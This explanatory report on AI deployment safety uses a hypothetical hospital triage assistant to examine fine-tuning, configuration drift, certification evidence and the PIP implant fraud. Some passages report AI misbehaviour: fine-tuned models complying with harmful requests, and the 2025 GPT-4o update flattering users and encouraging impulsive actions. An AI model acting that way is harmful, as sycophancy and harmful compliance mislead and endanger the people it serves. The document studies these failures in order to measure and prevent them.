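Changing only the random seed could noticeably change the result. In the most extreme case, two copies of Llama given the same training on the same data complied with 73% and 82% of the harmful requests. When the researchers trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, its safety declined much less, so the new content was probably the main cause of the decline.

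The hospital would be more likely to fine-tune a frontier model through the developer's service, where the developer may screen the examples. Screening may not be enough, since nothing in these examples would look harmful. Fraser and colleagues cite earlier research in which GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, also became more harmful after training on general collections of this kind.

Medical training can make a model better at medicine but less safe. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) describes a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, including attempts to talk the model out of its safeguards. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 5.60, and a version fine-tuned for medicine scored 4.50. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 6.40, and its fine-tuned version scored 4.85. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), the medical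 models Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than the general models they came from, but UltraMedical was consistently safer.

The hospital would therefore have to measure the effect on its own model, which is difficult. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models sometimes respond to safety tests with incoherent text, which automated judges score unreliably. The choice of test or judge could change the conclusion about whether fine-tuning had done harm. The developer's system card cannot replace these measurements, because it describes the original model. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that whoever did the fine-tuning is usually in the best position to measure the damage and repair it.

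### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

Suppose the hospital's record system releases a surgeon's letter only after the surgeon signs it, which can take two weeks. Nine days after a knee operation, a man writes on Friday evening that his calf has been sore since yesterday. The assistant searches his record and finds no mention of the operation, because the letter is still unsigned. The model marks the message as routine, which is reasonable for a sore calf with no recent surgery. The nurses open it on Monday, as the rules allow, but the man has a blood clot. The record system, the search, the model and the nurses have all done what was specified.

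Safety engineers call part of this problem the safety of the intended function, meaning whether a system is safe when it works as designed. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that engineers traditionally looked for failures, such as a sticking valve, and assumed that a system without failures was safe. Self-driving cars made that assumption hard to maintain, because a car can work exactly as designed and still misjudge a road its designers had not anticipated.

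Engineers sometimes assess a part before they know where it will go. The car industry calls such a part a "safety element out of context". McDermid and colleagues find this difficult even for an electric motor. A car might have one motor on the rear axle, two at the back, or one for each wheel, and the engineers have to analyse every arrangement. A frontier model has far more possible uses than a motor.

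Adding another safe part may not help much either. Suppose the assistant misses 2 in 100 urgent messages, and the hospital adds a second AI check that catches 90 in 100 when tested alone. If their mistakes are independent, the pair should miss about 2 in 1,000. But if both use the same model, and that model tends to overlook symptoms in the last line of a long message, the check may miss most of the messages the assistant missed, and the combined miss rate could stay close to 2 in 100. Engineers call this a common mode failure. McDermid and colleagues warn that even two different models are likely to have similar limitations if they learned from the same data.

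A well-designed deployment can also make up for an unreliable part. A model that misses 2% of urgent messages might be acceptable if a nurse reads every message within the hour anyway.

### Configuration drift

A test result applies to the system as tested. Configuration drift is any set of changes, made after an assessment, that leaves the running system different from the one assessed. The deployer, the developer or another supplier can cause drift, and the deployer may not know about it.

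In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT, and had to withdraw the update within days because it made the model much more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the new version endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

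OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

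OpenAI had tested the combined model as well. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and decided to release the update. It finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

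The name GPT-4o stayed the same throughout. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since launching it the previous May. It did not announce this one in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it has since promised to explain even small updates. An organisation that had assessed "GPT-4o in ChatGPT" in March would have had no warning that its assessment was out of date.

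A hospital that rents a fixed, dated version of a model is protected from this kind of surprise until the developer retires that version. It isn't protected from changes to the developer's filters, an upgrade to the record system, or a well-meaning edit to the instructions. The nurses may also become less careful, reading every draft closely in the first month but only skimming them after half a year of good drafts. No software log will record that change, although it may matter more than a new model version.

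Newer models are often safer, so refusing all changes would be a mistake. In OpenAI's simulated office tests, GPT-6 Astra caused harm less often without the confirmation policy than its predecessor did with it. The hospital needs to know what it assessed and to notice when the running system no longer matches it.

### The dispute over whether safety is a property of models

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question by looking at a model alone. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline, because the harm is in the linked web page, which the criminal need not show to the model. A model could therefore refuse to write phishing emails only by also refusing to write ordinary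 ones. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mostly outside the model, in email scanners and lists of malicious websites.

The argument is mainly about misuse, which is narrower than the title suggests, and its authors think it applies less strongly to accidents. They accept that some material, such as sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used, so developers should train models to refuse to produce it. They also exclude people's overreliance on flawed medical or legal advice, where they think it makes sense to study models.

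The hospital is worried about an accident rather than deliberate deception, but the central step of the phishing argument still applies. The model lacks a fact it would need to decide correctly, whether because a criminal hid the web page from it or because a faulty record search left out the operation. Better training cannot supply that fact.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements do not help anyone choose. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor mostly ask where safety can be assessed, while O'Keefe asks where it can usefully be improved. A developer that trains its model to recognise the signs of a blood clot probably makes every hospital's assistant a little safer, but it still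 cannot tell any of those hospitals whether its own assistant is safe enough.

McDermid and colleagues offer a more useful division, between upstream and downstream safety. Upstream safety is the work that developers of general-purpose models do on dangerous capabilities and safeguards, before anyone knows how a customer will use the model. Downstream safety is traditional safety engineering, which starts from a hazard in a particular setting, such as a syringe pump that delivers the wrong dose, and works back to its causes. The same humanoid robot needs different precautions in different places. In a care home, it has to limit the force it uses, because frail people may move unpredictably. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably the maintenance staff, who need to be able to switch off its autonomy before they come near.

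The upstream approach suits hazards that are present wherever the model is used, such as GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. The hospital's cautious instructions don't reduce that danger, because an attacker will write different ones. More than two years earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor wanted third parties rather than developers to lead the testing for this sort of ability, to give defenders early warning. The downstream approach suits hazards like the missed blood clot, the reply sent to the wrong patient and the nurse who has stopped checking.

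Sycophancy falls between the two, since the tendency is in the model but the harm depends on the setting. For such cases, McDermid and colleagues suggest that downstream engineers could take the weaknesses found in upstream tests and ask how each would appear in a particular application. They say the method needs further research, but the hospital could start by trying a few dozen messages in which patients play down their symptoms, as they often do. If a man writes that his chest pain is probably nothing and he doesn't want to bother anyone, a sycophantic model may agree with him and mark the message as routine. The hospital would be more likely to think of this test if the developer had tested for sycophancy and published the result, which OpenAI's launch process for GPT-4o did not provide for in April 2025.

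## The inference from a certified process to a safe deployment

The hospital has a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on file for the developer of its model, and it wants to know how likely its assistant is to mark an urgent message as routine. Anyone who argues from the certificate to the safety of the assistant relies on five premises, usually without writing them down:

1. The developer really follows the process that the auditors certified.
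2. Developers that follow such a process make safer products, on average, than developers that don't.
3. This model is typical of the products those developers make.
4. The model's safety carries over to the hospital's configuration.
5. Nothing relevant has changed since the assessment.

If the hospital is 90% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, it can be only 59% sure that all five are true (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). If any premise is false, the assistant may still be safe, but the certificate gives the hospital no good reason to think so.

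### How the premises can fail

A company may deceive its auditors, as the French manufacturer PIP did about the silicone in its breast implants. Auditors may also fail to check the evidence they are given. In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for its customers' security certificates and sending those customers to audit firms that approved whatever they received. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) treats the allegations as unproven, but notes that companies that relied on the certificates could be liable if the allegations are true.

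Fraud is probably less common than half-hearted compliance. A company can write the procedures, pass the audit and go on working much as before. Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019) call this symbolic adoption in *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, and suggest that many organisations seek certificates mainly to improve their image. Auditors who visit for a few days and work from samples may not notice.

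A process that everyone follows can still do little for safety. It might check the wrong things, or take up time that engineers would otherwise have spent on testing. Only data on outcomes can show whether a process makes products safer, and other industries have collected some.

Even if certified developers' products are safer on average, the one product the hospital is using may be worse than average. Factories can rely on averages because they make thousands of copies of the same thing. In *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, the MIT computer scientist Daniel Jackson argues that software is different because, even within one company, data about one product may not apply to another, especially a new one. For example, OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o went through the company's usual launch process.

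Jackson adds that data about one software product may not carry over from one installation to the next, because people use software in so many ways and places. A faulty record search or a missing line of instructions in the hospital's configuration could undo the model's good qualities.

The last premise, that nothing has changed, is particularly doubtful for software. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) cites a study of 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998. Faulty software caused 242 of them. In 192 of those cases, almost 80%, someone had introduced the defect while changing the software to fix or improve it. The figures are old, but AI developers and their customers change their systems much more often than device makers did in the 1990s.

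### One certificate for every deployment

Suppose 400 hospitals use the same developer's model to sort messages. At one, nurses read every message within the hour. At another, the record search omits recent operations and nurses check only one in ten routine messages. Both hospitals can show a visitor the same certificate, so the visitor can't use it to tell which hospital is more dangerous.

Evidence helps distinguish unsafe deployments from safe ones only if it is more likely to accompany one kind than the other. Among deployments of a certified developer's models, the probability of finding the certificate is 1 whether the deployment is safe or unsafe. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the certificate does not change the odds that a given deployment is unsafe.

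Even perfect certification would not show whether a particular deployment is safe. If auditors never made a mistake and the certified process halved the risk in every hospital, a hospital would have an excellent reason to choose the certified developer, but it still could not tell whether its own assistant was one of the unsafe ones that remained. The certificate would also be the same before and after a manager deleted "if in doubt, mark as urgent" from the assistant's instructions. System cards have a similar limitation because every customer running the same version has the same card, although the card does change with the version.

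A defender of certificates could fairly reply that facts about a group are evidence about its members when they are compared with people outside the group. A doctor who learns that a patient smokes has learned something about that patient, even though millions of other people smoke. Similarly, a certificate can help a buyer choose between a certified developer and an uncertified one. How much it helps depends on how much safer certified developers are than uncertified ones.

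### Certification and injuries at work

Nobody appears to have measured whether developers with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates produce safer AI. A good study would need many certified developers, a similar group without certificates, and comparable counts of the harm done by each group's products. Researchers have better data on workplace safety, where official bodies have collected injury figures for decades. The standard they have studied most is OHSAS 18001, the basis for the current ISO 45001. Like ISO/IEC 42001, OHSAS 18001 sets requirements for processes, not results.

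*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certification bodies with official injury data for individual American workplaces. The study paired certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group after certification. It estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%, and those that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%.

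Viswanathan and colleagues also found that the workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. This selection effect matters little to a buyer, who benefits from choosing a safer supplier whether certification made it safer or merely identified it. But it matters a great deal to a government considering compulsory certification, because once every company has a certificate, buyers can no longer use it to identify the careful ones. The researchers conclude that certification is a "credible indicator of superior average safety performance", and their evidence supports this.

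Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, also found that safety improved at 211 American manufacturers after certification. The gains were larger where operations were more complex and more tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. Earlier research by Levine and Toffel, cited by Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues, covered nearly 1,000 Californian companies and found that injury rates fell slightly among those that adopted ISO 9001, even though it is not a safety standard.

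Results from Spain were less favourable. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues used a government survey of 5,147 firms, of which 1,898 had OHSAS 18001 certificates. The certified firms had 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, against 62 in the others, and 0.8 serious accidents against 1.3. But they had more fatal accidents, 0.59 against 0.05, and this was the only statistically significant difference in the simple comparison. The gap in deaths was widest in mining and manufacturing. Fatal accidents are so rare that a few deaths in small firms could have produced this gap, so it is weak evidence that certification makes work more deadly.

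A more relevant figure for the hospital, from the same research, is that whether a firm had a certificate accounted for 0.1% or less of the variation between firms in each kind of accident. Certification can have a real average effect and still be almost useless for predicting what will happen at one firm, because firms differ so much for other reasons. In this survey, the average rate of minor accidents was 150 per 1,000 employees in construction and 18 in public administration and education, a much larger gap than the difference of eight between certified and uncertified firms.

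Selection also worked differently in Spain. Industries with more accidents had a higher proportion of certified firms, perhaps because firms doing dangerous work were under more pressure to reassure customers and regulators. The survey covered only one period, so it could not show whether firms became safer after certification. But the contrast with the American results suggests that a buyer should not assume the most careful companies are the ones that apply for certification. AI developers also face public pressure to look responsible.

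Canada's Certificate of Recognition programme audits employers' safety management systems. *Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system lead to...* (Macpherson and McLeod, 2026) matched 346 certified firms in Ontario with 310 similar uncertified ones from 2009 to 2020. Relative to the change in the uncertified firms, the certified firms' rate of injuries that kept people off work fell by 28% (rate ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.84). Their rate of high-impact injuries fell by 20%, and their rate of injuries that involved no time off work did not change.

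The benefit was concentrated in construction, in larger firms and in those certified recently. Macpherson and McLeod found no effect outside construction, and they warn that even the large improvement in construction could reflect an unmeasured difference between the two groups. Because the effect varied so much by industry, it is risky to apply any of these percentages to AI.

In British Columbia and Alberta, firms in the same programme reduced their injury rates by 12 to 14% more than other firms did, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019). The research there also found that injury rates differed clearly and consistently between certified firms that had just reached the 80% pass mark and those that had scored 96% or more, as quoted in Link2Build's *Measuring the ‘COR effect’*. Six of the audit's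 14 elements accounted for most of the difference, including hazard assessment, training, inspections, and accident investigation. Both groups hold the same certificate, so a buyer who can persuade a supplier to share the audit report will probably learn more from it than from the certificate.

In all this research, the people at risk worked for the certified firm, often under the procedures that the auditors had examined. The developer's procedures affect the hospital's patients much less directly, because another organisation has written the instructions, connected the records and trained the nurses. Any benefit to patients from the developer's certificate is therefore likely to be weaker.

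### Factory inspections and product recalls

There is less evidence about customers, but one large study of medical devices comes closer to the hospital's situation. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, tested whether the results of US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of device factories predicted later recalls. The data covered seven years, 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls from 2,244 factories, according to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), an announcement from the journal's publisher.

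The result of an investigator's first inspection of a factory was a good predictor of recalls, but the results became unreliable as the same investigator returned. Regardless of what the inspection found, the risk of a recall was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit than after the first, and 57% higher after the third. Siemsen suggested that managers and investigators get used to each other, which allows the factory to relax its standards. This is an interpretation, since the researchers had records of visits and recalls but not of relationships between managers and investigators. They estimated that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, a fifth of the total, for an extra $800,000 in travel.

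The study supports process assessment in general, because it shows that an outsider who examines a factory can learn something about the products it will make. It also suggests that the value of an assessment depends on who carries it out. An FDA investigator works for the government, whereas a company seeking certification pays for its own audits and may keep the same certifier for many years. If familiarity weakens FDA inspections, it could well weaken certification audits too.

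### Security certificates and break-ins

Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme, certifies that an organisation has five basic technical controls, including firewalls and prompt security updates, against common attacks. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) cites insurance data for 2022 in which certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than those with the same policy but no certificate. In the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister put the reduction in the likelihood of a claim at 92%.

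These figures are far higher than anything in the research on injuries. Selection may explain part of the difference, since Pye Tait Consulting think certified organisations may already have been more inclined towards good security. The scheme is also more specific than a management system standard. Someone has to confirm that the firewall is on, and at the higher of the scheme's two levels an independent tester checks a sample of the equipment. An ISO 27001 certificate for information security management doesn't guarantee as much. In the evaluation's survey, 42% of the 53 organisations that had ISO 27001 certificates but not Cyber Essentials said they met only some of the five basic controls. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, though the organisations had little reason to exaggerate their failings.

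*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) brings together 18 studies of security measures, and one of its findings shows how selection can mislead. It concerns multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity when they log in. Among ransomware victims, 69% of the organisations with this measure paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. A second login step does not obviously help anyone restore their files after an attack, so the organisations that had it were probably better run in other respects, such as keeping backups.

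Selection can also hide a benefit. Woods and Böhme (2021) explain in *SoK: Quantifying cyber risk* that simple statistics can link higher security spending to more break-ins, presumably because attractive targets both spend more and are attacked more. Once researchers account for threat and exposure, better security is associated with fewer break-ins. A raw comparison of certified and uncertified companies can therefore overstate or understate the benefit of certification.

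The 2024 review also found that how an organisation carries out a measure matters more than whether it has the measure. Multi-factor authentication reduced the risk of a break-in by 99% for individual Microsoft accounts, but it ranked last of eleven measures for reducing claims when the insurance broker Marsh compared whole organisations. This may be because large organisations introduce it unevenly and leave some accounts unprotected. A certificate that records only whether a control exists would not show such gaps.

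South Korea has a security certificate, ISMS-P, modelled on ISO 27001. Asia Business Daily's *Get-Out-of-Fines?* reports that 27 of the 263 certified companies, about 10%, had suffered data breaches, and that none of them had lost its certificate. The article followed a breach affecting 33.7 million customers of the online retailer Coupang, whose certificate covered all its services. SK Telecom, which also broke the data protection law, had a certificate for only some of its customer services. Critics said the system had become a formality, but the 10% figure does not prove this, because nobody has published the rate for similar uncertified companies.

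In April 2026 the Korean government announced a certification reform that, according to the law firm Shin & Kim, is meant to address the gap between compliance on paper and actual security. Assessors will visit sites, watch live demonstrations and try to break into the systems, and regulators will have clearer grounds for withdrawing certificates. The certificate will keep its name but depend much more on tests of the systems themselves.

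### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule can show how much a certificate should change the hospital's estimate of the risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of deployments built on uncertified developers' models are unsafe, compared with 8% of those built on certified developers' models. Certification is then associated with a 20% lower risk, the same reduction that Viswanathan and colleagues estimated for injuries. Suppose also that half of all deployments use a certified developer's model, and that the hospital can run a local test of its own configuration. Of all deployments, 20% of unsafe ones and 95% of safe ones would pass this test.

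The table starts from 2,000 deployments, 1,000 of each kind.

| What the hospital knows | Unsafe | Safe | Chance that the deployment is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 180 | 1,820 | 9% |
| The developer is certified | 80 | 920 | 8% |
| The developer is certified and the deployment passed the local test | 16 | 874 | 1.8% |
| The developer is uncertified and the deployment passed the local test | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
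| The developer is certified and the deployment failed the local test | 64 | 46 | 58% |

Bayes' rule gives the same results without counting. It multiplies the odds that a deployment is unsafe by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the deployment is unsafe divided by its probability if the deployment is safe. Certified developers account for 44.4% of the unsafe deployments and 50.5% of the safe ones, so the certificate's ratio is 0.88. The odds start at 9 to 91, and multiplying them by 0.88 gives 8 to 92. Unsafe deployments pass the local test 20% of the time and safe ones 95% of the time, so passing it has a ratio of 0.21 and cuts the odds by almost four-fifths.

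With these figures, a deployment that has passed the test on an uncertified developer's model is much less likely to be unsafe (2.3%) than an untested one on a certified developer's model (8%). The certificate is still useful after the test, since the chance that a deployment is unsafe falls from 2.3% to 1.8% if the developer is also certified. A hospital choosing between two otherwise equal developers should therefore take the certified one.

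The conclusion depends on having a good test. If 80% of unsafe deployments passed it, a pass would lower the estimated risk for a certified developer's model only from 8% to 6.8%, and the test would be little more useful than the certificate. A hospital that tries a dozen easy messages and sees no mistakes may have a test this weak. Showing that a local test catches four out of five unsafe deployments takes many test cases and some knowledge of what unsafe deployments look like.

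Certificates might also be more informative than the example assumes. If only 5% of certified developers' deployments were unsafe, learning that the developer was certified would lower the hospital's estimate of the risk from 7.5% to 5%, a worthwhile improvement. But the hospital would still do better with the local test, and however much certification improved, it could not show whether the hospital's own assistant was among the unsafe ones.

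### Why a failed audit can say more than a passed one

An audit can be much more informative when a developer fails it than when the developer passes. In another invented example, auditors examine every developer, and those that pass account for 98% of the safe deployments and 90% of the unsafe ones. If 9% of all deployments are unsafe, learning that a deployment's developer passed lowers the probability that the deployment is unsafe only to 8.3%, while learning that the developer failed raises it to 33%.

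This happens because about 97% of the deployments in the example come from developers that passed. The average of the two revised figures, weighted by how often each result occurs, must equal the original 9%. A pass is so common that it can't move the estimate far from 9%, though a rare result such as a fail can.

A passed audit supports the safety of a deployment only if all five premises hold, but one bad finding can undermine the developer's evidence on its own. If auditors discover that a developer keeps no reliable record of which model version it is serving, all its customers have reason to doubt that the published test results describe the model they are using. Some findings matter far less, such as a missing signature on a training record, which would not justify a hospital switching off its assistant.

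Buyers seldom hear about failures because certifiers keep most of their findings confidential. If a developer has no certificate, buyers often can't tell whether it failed an audit or never applied for one. Some companies also keep their certificates after serious incidents, as the 27 in South Korea did. A hospital can still ask its supplier what problems auditors found in recent years and how the supplier responded. A refusal would also be informative, though less than a bad report.

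### The case for direct evidence

The National Research Council's committee on software dependability defined a dependable system as one that people can rely on to produce the intended results, without harmful ones, in its intended environment. In the committee's view, "dependable" has no useful meaning until someone specifies those results and that environment. On this definition, a developer cannot show that its model is dependable in general, because the claim must also cover the setting where the model is used, such as a particular hospital and its patients.

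The National Research Council committee concluded that a rigorous process is essential but "is not per se evidence of dependability". It wanted developers to state exactly what their system would do and under what conditions, and to supply evidence and an argument that an independent person could check. The committee called this a dependability case. It is closely related to a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting.

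One of the committee's reasons was that, in 2007, there was too little data on software failures to show that any method of development reliably produced dependable software. This argument would weaken if someone collected the data, as researchers have since done for workplace safety. The committee's other main reason would still hold, because it concerns how systems are put together. A component that is dependable in one system might not be dependable in another. The committee also counted people as components. If a system is safe only when people act in a certain way, the evidence should include an estimate of how likely they are to do so. For the hospital, that means finding out how often nurses read the drafts they approve.

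Jackson, who drew heavily on the committee's work, illustrates why the claim should be about the world outside the software. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw. Its software was supposed to prevent pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, so the designers had made it wait until the wheels were turning. The aircraft slid on the water without its wheels turning, so the software kept reverse thrust off, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. The software had met its specification, but the designers should have been concerned with whether the aircraft was on the ground. The hospital could make the same mistake by checking only that the model marks the right messages as urgent, when a patient with a blood clot needs a nurse to read the message in time.

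Process evidence is still needed in such a case, because only careful records can show that the software in use is the software that people tested. The committee also thought that an evaluator should look at the organisation behind the evidence, including its staff and track record. It attributed much of aviation software's excellent record to the industry's safety culture, and suggested that the main benefit of the industry's software standard might be the culture it encourages. The committee had no measurements to support this suggestion, but if it is right, certifying a developer's processes could make its models safer in ways that no list of procedures captures.

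The direct approach is expensive, and the committee admitted that it requires expertise that is in short supply. The committee also expected that compelling evidence could be assembled at a reasonable cost only for small components, and a frontier model is large. For complex systems, it advised having a small, simple component guarantee each critical property even if the rest of the system fails. The hospital could follow this advice with a rule that sends every message from a patient who has had an operation in the past six weeks straight to a nurse, whatever the model decides. The software team could test this rule thoroughly in an afternoon. The rule should take its dates from the operating theatre's schedule, because the surgeon's letter may not be signed yet.

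## Product safety: certified factories and unsafe products

Regulators of physical products can trust a manufacturer's procedures, examine its products, or do some of each. European law allows all three approaches, sometimes for the same product. Under the first approach, the French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone for more than seven years while its quality system had a valid approval. Courts have since established in detail what its auditors saw and missed.

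### The EU's conformity assessment modules

A manufacturer selling a regulated product in the European Union puts a CE mark on it to declare that it meets the legal requirements. For riskier products, the manufacturer usually needs approval from a notified body, a certifier authorised by a member state. The European Union's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008) lists standard assessment procedures, called modules. The law on each kind of product states which modules its manufacturers may use.

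| Module | What the notified body examines | What the approval covers |
|---|---|---|
| B, type examination | The design documents and, usually, a specimen | The design, known as the type |
| D, production quality assurance | The quality system for production and final testing | The factory's ability to copy the type |
| F, product verification | Every product, or a random sample of each batch | The products themselves |
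| G, unit verification | One individual product | That product |
| H, full quality assurance | The quality system for design, production and testing | The manufacturer's system |
| H1 | The same as H, and the design documents | The system and the design |

Module B covers only the design, so a manufacturer has to combine it with another module, such as D or F, that covers production. With B and D, the notified body approves the type and then trusts an audited factory to reproduce it, while with B and F it also checks the finished products. Under H, no outsider has to examine a specimen. The manufacturer runs an approved quality system and declares "under its sole responsibility" that its products comply (nlfnorm.cz, *Module H*).

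Lawmakers choose modules according to the type of product, the risks and the burden on manufacturers. Under a Council decision of 1990, reproduced by the Swedish legal site lagen.nu, they must also give manufacturers who may use modules based on quality assurance the option of a route without them, and vice versa.

The highest-risk products usually need more direct evidence. For respirators and other equipment that protects people from deadly risks, EU law does not allow H and requires a type examination followed by either D or random checks of the products. Manufacturers of pressure vessels may use H for the second-highest hazard category. For the highest category they need at least H1, and the notified body must then make unannounced visits and examine the vessels.

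The 1993 directive on medical devices gave manufacturers of the riskiest devices, known as Class III, a similar choice. They could have their full quality system approved and their design documents examined, much as in H1, or they could have a type examination, followed by either approval of their production quality or checks on the products. PIP chose the first route.

### UL's return visits

UL Solutions, an American certification company whose mark appears on many electrical goods, first tests a sample of the product. Its engineers then visit the factory repeatedly to check that the manufacturer is still making the product that was tested. According to UL Solutions' *FUStart Presentation June 2023* (2023), these visits are normally unannounced, and their frequency depends on the product.

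At the first inspection, the engineer checks that day's production against the original certification requirements and examines the critical components. UL Solutions tells customers that on later visits the engineer checks a randomly selected item from the production line. The company also re-tests some samples in its own laboratories.

Under UL Solutions' *UL Mark Surveillance requirements* (2023), manufacturers must also have an effective quality system, with inspection, documentation, calibration and control of materials. An engineer who looks at a few kettles has no direct evidence about the thousands made between visits. The quality system gives some reason to expect that those kettles match too, and checking samples tests that expectation.

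But a matching product is only as safe as the one UL tested. If the laboratory overlooked a hazard, every faithful copy will have it, and the engineer at the factory will find nothing wrong.

### How PIP passed its audits

PIP's notified body, the German certification company TÜV Rheinland, approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. In 2003 the EU moved breast implants into Class III, so PIP also had to submit its design. It did so on 25 February 2004, and TÜV issued a certificate 19 days later. The design file specified a gel from the American supplier NuSil.

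By then PIP had been using a different gel for more than a year. Criminal investigators dated the change to October 2002, the month TÜV first renewed its approval. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP* reports that PIP filled implants with its own cheap gel to save money. TÜV had therefore examined a design that the factory no longer followed for at least part of its production.

PIP deceived the auditors by giving them documents showing that it used the approved gel and by deleting the other materials from its purchasing database. When staff knew that an audit was coming, they hid the unapproved gel. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) records eight TÜV visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, so staff always had time to do this. TÜV later told the French courts that it had carried out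 thirteen audits, on average one every eleven and a half months.

According to the EU court's summary, TÜV also never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. The French courts, which had the results of the criminal investigation, took a different view of the records. Auditors had told investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was among the first steps in a surveillance audit, and they had reviewed PIP's purchasing department at audits from November 2004 on.

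PIP had deleted its other records, but those of the approved gel were genuine. They showed that purchases from NuSil fell sharply after 2002 and that PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004. It made about 20,000 of these implants that year, but nobody compared the two figures.

The audit method made this easy to miss. TÜV argued in court that its job was to check, from samples, whether PIP ordered, received, tested and stored materials according to its procedures. An auditor who finds ten sampled orders correct still doesn't know whether the company should have placed a hundred orders in total.

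Injury reports did not expose the fraud quickly either. According to an official French report that TÜV cited, about 0.04% of PIP's silicone implants ruptured between 2002 and 2007, a normal rate for the industry, and the rate rose only at the end of 2009. TÜV had an interest in making this argument, but if the figure is right, a surgeon who chose PIP for its safety record would have had no warning for years.

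In March 2010 the French medical products agency inspected the factory and found that PIP had made many implants with an unapproved gel. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. The French health ministry advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution, because they could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP* gives the agency's estimate of 300,000 affected women worldwide and its count of more than 7,500 ruptures. A court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013, and an appeal court upheld the convictions of the company's managers in 2016.

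### What the courts decided about TÜV

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. PIP was insolvent, so she claimed €40,000 from TÜV, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had read PIP's invoices and delivery notes. She lost twice, with the German appeal court holding that regular announced visits were enough when TÜV had no reason to suspect anything.

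Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU Court of Justice what the 1993 directive required. In February 2017, the EU court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court reasoned that a notified body could not do its job if it were free to ignore such evidence. It also held that notified bodies' work was meant to protect patients, although national law would decide when they could claim compensation.

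The Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) dismissed Schmitt's final appeal in June 2017 (*Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie*). In 2020, it ruled that other patients could not base a claim on TÜV's contract with PIP (*Urteil VII ZR 151/18*).

The French courts disagreed with each other for a decade.

| Date | Court | Decision about TÜV |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Toulon commercial court | Liable |
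| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Not at fault |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | Quashed the 2015 decision and sent the case to Paris |
| January 2021 | Versailles appeal court | In TÜV's favour |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court, in another case | Liable |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | Liable from September 2006 to April 2010 |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Upheld the findings of fault by Aix and Paris, but sent questions about the period of liability to Lyon |

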